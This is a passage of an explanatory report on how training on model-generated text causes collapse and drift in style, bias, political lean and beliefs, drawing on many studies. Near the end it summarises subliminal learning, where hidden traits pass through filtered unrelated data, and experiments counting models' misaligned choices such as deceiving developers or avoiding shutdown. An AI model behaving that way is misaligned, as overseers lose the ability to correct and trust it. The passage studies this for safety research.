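A stronger model is not always better at selecting synthetic data for training. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and then compared ways of selecting summaries to train the next model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections improved the next model. The best method kept the summaries closest to ones written by professionals, so it only works when professional summaries are available.

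How little outside help is enough? Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analyse a procedure that repeats these steps:

1. The current model answers every question several times, and a check keeps the correct answers.
2. An outside source, such as a group of people, answers the questions that the model got wrong. Most of these answers may be wrong too.
3. The next model trains on both sets of answers and all the earlier data.

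They prove that the model can reach any level of accuracy short of perfection if the outside source gets at least some fixed fraction β (beta) of its questions right. With a suitable weight on the outside answers, an error rate of ε (epsilon) takes about this many rounds:

[ln(2/ε) + 2] / β + 1

Reaching a 5% error rate takes 58 rounds if the source is right 10% of the time, and 570 if it is right 1% of the time. The proof assumes that the check on the model's answers is never wrong and that each model reproduces its training data exactly. It also assumes that the source keeps its success rate when only the hardest questions are left, which is a strong assumption about people who were right only 10% of the time at the start.

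Amin and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, over five rounds. These are its scores on new problems:

| Training | School mathematics | Python programming |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its correct answers plus outside help | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

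The outside help was a set of answers from the original Gemma model, which the researchers had sorted with an answer key. The new information therefore came from the key rather than from better writing. This help made a clear difference in mathematics but hardly any in programming, where the researchers had only 374 training problems.

A biased check on synthetic data eventually biases the models trained on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that repeated training on checked data can help at first, but eventually pulls the model towards the answers the checker favours. If an editor wrongly thinks that citric acid ruins kettles and rejects every article recommending it, later models will stop recommending it, however good the first model was.

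### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to a perfect check. In a language such as Lean, a proof is written as computer code, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The test is the same whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof. In the formula, ψ is practically zero and p* is close to 100%, so a developer can let a model fail 999 times in 1,000 and still train on the one proof that passes.

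Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended or is worth learning. A model could fill a corpus with millions of true but trivial variations on 2 + 2 = 4, so developers still need to select for variety and difficulty. Tests for computer code are a weaker check, because a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. No comparable automatic check exists for most of the kettle article.

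### Should a developer discard text marked as AI-made?

A mark identifies where a text came from but doesn't measure its quality. If the 100 answers in the earlier example all carried a watermark, a filter that removed marked text would delete the 40 right answers along with the 60 wrong ones, whereas the imperfect check would keep 36 of the right ones.

Niklaus and colleagues provide more direct evidence that AI-made text can be worth keeping. When they replaced half of a corpus of high-quality web pages with AI rewrites of low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A filter that removed all AI-made text would have deleted those rewrites.

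But this does not show that AI text from the open web is equally useful. The kettle article was generated from a one-line request, so it is more like textbook-style data than a rephrased document, and textbook-style data helped less in the Meta study. A developer also knows what its own generator worked from and which checks the output passed, but cannot learn either from a watermark. It therefore makes sense to examine watermarked text more closely, for example by running code or checking proofs, or to limit how many articles come from the same model.

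People may already have done some of the checking. *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote in the early days of the image generator DALL·E 2, argues that recognising a good output is easier than creating one. People post their better results, and others share, edit and imitate them. Even someone who posts a bad picture to mock it supplies a label that later models can learn from.

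But many site owners choose articles for clicks, not truth. Under the formula for p*, if people are twice as likely to publish a right answer as a wrong one, right answers stay in the majority until two thirds of what the model generates is wrong. If people are instead twice as likely to publish a false but exciting claim as a true one, right answers lose their majority once a third is wrong. Yi and colleagues also cite work showing that repeated selection by human preference reduces variety, even when it gives people more of what they like.

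Gwern's argument is strongest for pictures and code, because the person posting them can usually spot a deformed hand or a program that crashes. It is weaker for factual articles, because someone who asked a chatbot a question they couldn't answer may not notice its mistakes. It hardly applies to the owner of the 18 sites on subjects such as eggs, who is unlikely to have read every post.

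## Do values, opinions and style drift when models learn from models?

Training on model-made text can change how a later model writes and what it recommends without making it less capable. If most articles about cleaning kettles come from chatbots that favour vinegar and five-step lists, the next chatbot may do the same. Value drift is a change across model generations in the opinions, preferences or behaviour that models show.

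In experiments, researchers have produced drift in writing style, social and political opinions, and behaviour that matters for safety. The effects of repeated training are mostly small when human text makes up most of the data, but a small amount of text can have a large effect on a behaviour if it directly concerns that behaviour.

### Grammar and variety

A model's output can become less varied while staying correct. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained a language model on its own logic expressions, which a program could check. The expressions stayed correct but became less diverse, and the size of the decline depended on the share of generated data. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it. Checking each answer separately would miss this loss.

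Human languages change in a similar way. When people learn an invented language from earlier learners and pass it on, irregular forms tend to disappear because they are harder to learn. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether language models lose these forms too. They had LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages each, fine-tuned a fresh copy of each original model on its passages, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation's passages replaced the previous ones.

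By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence patterns had kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, as did sentences built for emphasis, such as "it was the vinegar that ruined the kettle". Patterns like these, which depend on context, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones. Irregular verb forms became 43% less common. "Wrung" had turned into "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

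Guo and Wu's team scored how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone who looked only at the first three generations could mistake the start of the decline for better writing.

Filtering helped when it selected for content. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage, for example on whether a reader could answer questions from it, and kept the best 70%. With this filter, the consistency score was 0.48 after ten generations, and irregular verb forms fell by only 15%. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference. Developers' quality filters may therefore slow some of the loss, although there is no obvious reason why a filter that favours encyclopaedic prose would preserve rhetorical questions.

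A steady supply of human text also helps. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models for 20 generations on samples from a growing pool of human and generated posts. With tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the new posts were synthetic. Quality and variety fell somewhat when the synthetic share was an eighth and more when it was a quarter, and the decline levelled off when the share reached about a half.

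Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for the August 2026 crawl is close to the level at which tweets deteriorated. But the tweet result doesn't carry over directly, because each model trained on only 4,000 posts and the losses varied by source. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one site's human text rarely predicted what happened to generated text for another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant links were between different sites. Generated product reviews could therefore become repetitive while encyclopaedia articles stayed varied, and an average over the whole corpus would not show this.

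### How stereotypes grow

A model can exaggerate a stereotype by choosing the most likely answer every time. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of female healthcare workers who could be nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the labels in the training data are "nurse", a model that always picks the likelier label calls every woman in these photos a nurse. When people post photos with these labels and a developer collects them, the next training set contains an even larger share of "nurse" labels. A model that instead picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged.

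Suppose people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. Let δ (delta) be the most that one round of training can shift the bias away from that of its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total shift is never more than:

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit on drift is about 1.3δ when a model labels 24% of the new examples, 2δ at 50% and 5δ at 80%. Human labels therefore keep the drift finite, but the limit is useful only if δ is small.

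In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, half the pictures in a photo collection were of dogs. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels. A second collection included activities where 70% of the people in the human-labelled photos were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women, and 16 rounds of feedback raised this to 97%. Most of the rise from 70% to 97% was therefore present before any model had learned from another. For activities in which men were more common, the share labelled as men rose.

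Drift also depends on how a model chooses its words. When GPT-2 generated 80% of the new text by searching for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. When it drew words at random from the likely ones, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic language became slightly rarer with the first method and did not increase with the second. Chatbots usually draw words at random, which should limit this kind of drift. But advanced models tend to give their top choice for the next word a higher probability, so their random draws may produce results closer to those of the search method.

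In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured gender bias over five rounds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on human-written biographies from 28 professions, then repeatedly on biographies it had written. In one version, the model continued the openings of human biographies. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. The gender gap below measures how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

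| Training | Gender gap, continued biographies | Knowledge score | Gender gap, new biographies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| Synthetic, round 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general performance clearly deteriorates, and the first-round results support this. In later rounds the knowledge score fell sharply, and in the second version the gender gap returned almost to its starting point, perhaps because the model could no longer reliably recognise people's professions. Training on the human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so synthetic text was not the only cause.

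### Political opinions

Political opinions can become less extreme when models learn from models. Kovač's team repeated their experiment with five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced many of the extreme ones on both sides. Strongly partisan mixtures moved towards the centre, moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones ended up leaning left. The team used another language model to measure political lean, so that model's bias may have affected the results.

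The language of the training data also matters. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) found that GPT models gave more conservative answers on political topics in Polish and more liberal ones in Swedish, in line with attitudes in Poland and Sweden. They take this as strong evidence that the bias came from the training data. If companies filled Polish websites with chatbot articles translated from English, this difference might shrink in later models.

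Instruction training can add a political lean. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 news articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. The instruction-trained models showed a consistent political bias, unlike the base models, which had only been pretrained. Most chatbots are instruction-trained, so a lean one developer introduces late in training can enter another developer's pretraining data through the web.

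### Can users and chatbots lock in a false belief?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that citric acid ruins kettles. The developer trains the next version on such conversations, the new version repeats the claim, and the user takes this as independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can make a population permanently confident in a false belief, an outcome they call lock-in.

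Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who learn only from their own observations and from the AI. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Lock-in occurs if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. A chatbot with millions of users may still not pass the threshold, because a model that learns from millions of people probably gives each of them very little weight. If that weight, λ₁, shrinks to 1/(N − 1), lock-in occurs only if users trust the AI more than themselves (λ₂ > 1).

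Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano played people with different opinions. Another copy summarised everyone's views and presented itself as an authority. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulated people received no new outside evidence, which makes agreement easier than in real life.

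The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in messages that people had sent to GPT models, using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Over a year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

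The study looked at real users, but it measured their messages, not the models' values. Other things, such as who used the site or what they used it for, could have changed at the same time as the model versions. The study therefore gives some support to the idea of a feedback loop, but it does not show that deployed models' values have drifted because they trained on model output. Walker and Timoneda also studied deployed models, but they compared languages, not successive generations.

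### What happens when people pick the best output?

People publish only some of what a model produces. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only those that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly training a model on outputs chosen this way moves it towards the preferences of the people choosing.

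Suppose a chatbot recommends vinegar in half of its articles and citric acid in the other half. It always writes two articles, and the user publishes one. If both recommend the same method, the choice makes no difference. If they differ, users pick vinegar 60% of the time. With p as the current share of vinegar articles, the share among published articles is:

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both articles recommend vinegar, and the second covers mixed pairs. Starting from 50%, the share of articles recommending vinegar rises to 55% after one generation, about 60% after two and 89% after ten. It keeps approaching 100%, even though users choose citric acid over vinegar 40% of the time. If users choose from four articles instead of two, the share after one generation is about 57.5%.

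Developers deliberately use a similar process when they train chatbots on human ratings. Ferbach and colleagues show that if users could choose from an unlimited number of outputs, repeated curation would have the same effect as that training, and the effect would grow stronger with each generation. People's choices about what to publish are enough to cause this, even if no developer collects ratings.

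Human articles limit the drift. Suppose human writers always recommend vinegar half the time and each model trains on a fixed mixture of human and curated articles. The same formula then gives these long-run results:

| Share of curated AI articles in the training data | Vinegar's eventual share of the model's articles |
|---|---|
| 24% | 52% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

The preference barely matters in this example if AI-generated text makes up its estimated share of the web. It would matter more if AI articles dominated the subject, if users' preferences were stronger, or if human writers began to copy the chatbot's advice.

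### Whose preferences does the model learn?

The preferences that matter are those of whoever selects the text. When users select it, the people who publish most have the most influence. The owner of the 18 sites on subjects such as eggs has published far more than any ordinary chatbot user and probably chooses articles that attract visitors. Platforms influence that choice by deciding which pages appear in search results. Developers then select again with quality filters, many of which were trained on examples that a model wrote or graded. Some of the preferences that reach a later model may therefore come from an earlier one.

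People can also select outputs to manipulate the models trained on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image generator that produced more and more aeroplanes because simulated users liked them best. Hostile users could steer the model away from other users' preferences, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent this. A group that wanted chatbots to recommend one brand of descaler could try the same by publishing only the answers that mention it.

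People's tastes may also change as they see more AI output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' preferences and the model change together. Both may drift, and variety may collapse. A developer could not detect this drift by asking whether users still like the output, because users' standards would have changed too.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

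Models can also pick up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain how Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
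3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for cats from training data that never mentions cats, so filtering out text about cats can't prevent it. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from independently trained ones.

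Researchers disagree about how often this would happen outside a laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

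Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training a whole model. They also found it between different models, though it was usually much weaker. They compared students with control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
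|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differed in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. These models were tiny, many with 160 million parameters. Longer training strengthened the preference but damaged their language ability. Nief's team used models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, so their results may be a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning.

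Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. The teacher's preference had changed how often it chose certain numbers, and the student could learn the preference from those frequencies alone. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between different models to parts of the signal that only the same model can use.

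The student may not learn exactly what the teacher preferred. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences for similar things often increase too, sometimes by more than the original preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that some preferences also carry over to images. When they used a student as the part of an image generator that reads prompts, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles did not carry over. They also developed a way to identify nearly every student's hidden preference from its parameters, which could help developers inspect open-weight models.

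This matters more for distillation than for web crawls. A distilled dataset may consist entirely of one teacher's answers, and developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the output of a close relative. On the web, text from many models is mixed with human writing, which should weaken any single model's signal. However, Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose, so using different base models for teacher and student offers only partial protection.

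### When models read about AI

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from research papers to films about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models imitate the behaviour described. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. The data for two others included synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the corpus, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

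They then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the 4,174 questions, and the other 1,503 had no matching documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
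| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples create bad behaviour, because guessing would give 50% and there was no rise on questions without matching documents. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that good examples help, and the fall extended to new situations. But choosing the better of two written answers is easier than behaving well during a long task.

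Models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the added documents, so synthetic text can improve a model's behaviour if developers choose what it describes. Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most four points.

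### Does later training undo the drift?

Drift in the base model may matter even though developers train chatbots to behave well after pretraining. In Tice's experiment, this later training reduced the differences between models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

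The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary model after the same later training. The bad examples may have made misaligned behaviour easier for that training to target. Other ways of adding such examples did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The effect of bad text in pretraining therefore depends on how and when the developer uses it, as well as on how much there is.

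Later training can also cause drift. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows the opinions of Llama-3-3B through fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training with PPO, a common method, mostly preserved the opinions from fine-tuning. DPO, another common method, strengthened those opinions when the preferred answers agreed with them and partly changed them when the answers did not. Developers use much of their distilled data in fine-tuning, so a teacher model's opinions can enter at that stage and survive preference training.

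A second objection is that laboratory loops use far more synthetic data than real corpora do. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of rapid drift across the whole web, since the changes were small when a sixteenth of the tweets were synthetic and would be small at 24% in the vinegar example. It is less reassuring for narrow subjects. Documents about AI made up only 1% of Tice's corpus, but there were thousands of them for each matching question. A developer who checks only the overall synthetic share would miss this concentration.

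### Rules that affect whose habits spread

If bans in terms of service lead more developers to train on Qwen's answers, the student models that also started from a Qwen model are the most likely to pick up hidden traits. A licence that requires developers to name the teacher model would help outsiders spot these cases, and it would be more useful if it also required the exact version.

Labels could help developers limit the influence of any one model. A developer who could read every company's watermark could cap each model's share of the training data instead of removing all AI text. A company that can read only its own watermark can filter out its own models' text, which keeps its new models from relearning the old ones' habits, but a larger share of the remaining data may then come from its rivals' models.

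The EU doesn't require visible labels on AI-generated text that an editor has checked, so a filter that removes labelled text would make later models learn more from editors' choices and less from unreviewed output. Opt-outs could have the opposite effect on news. Where AI-written summaries replace withdrawn reporting in the training data, the models that wrote them influence which facts and opinions later models learn from.
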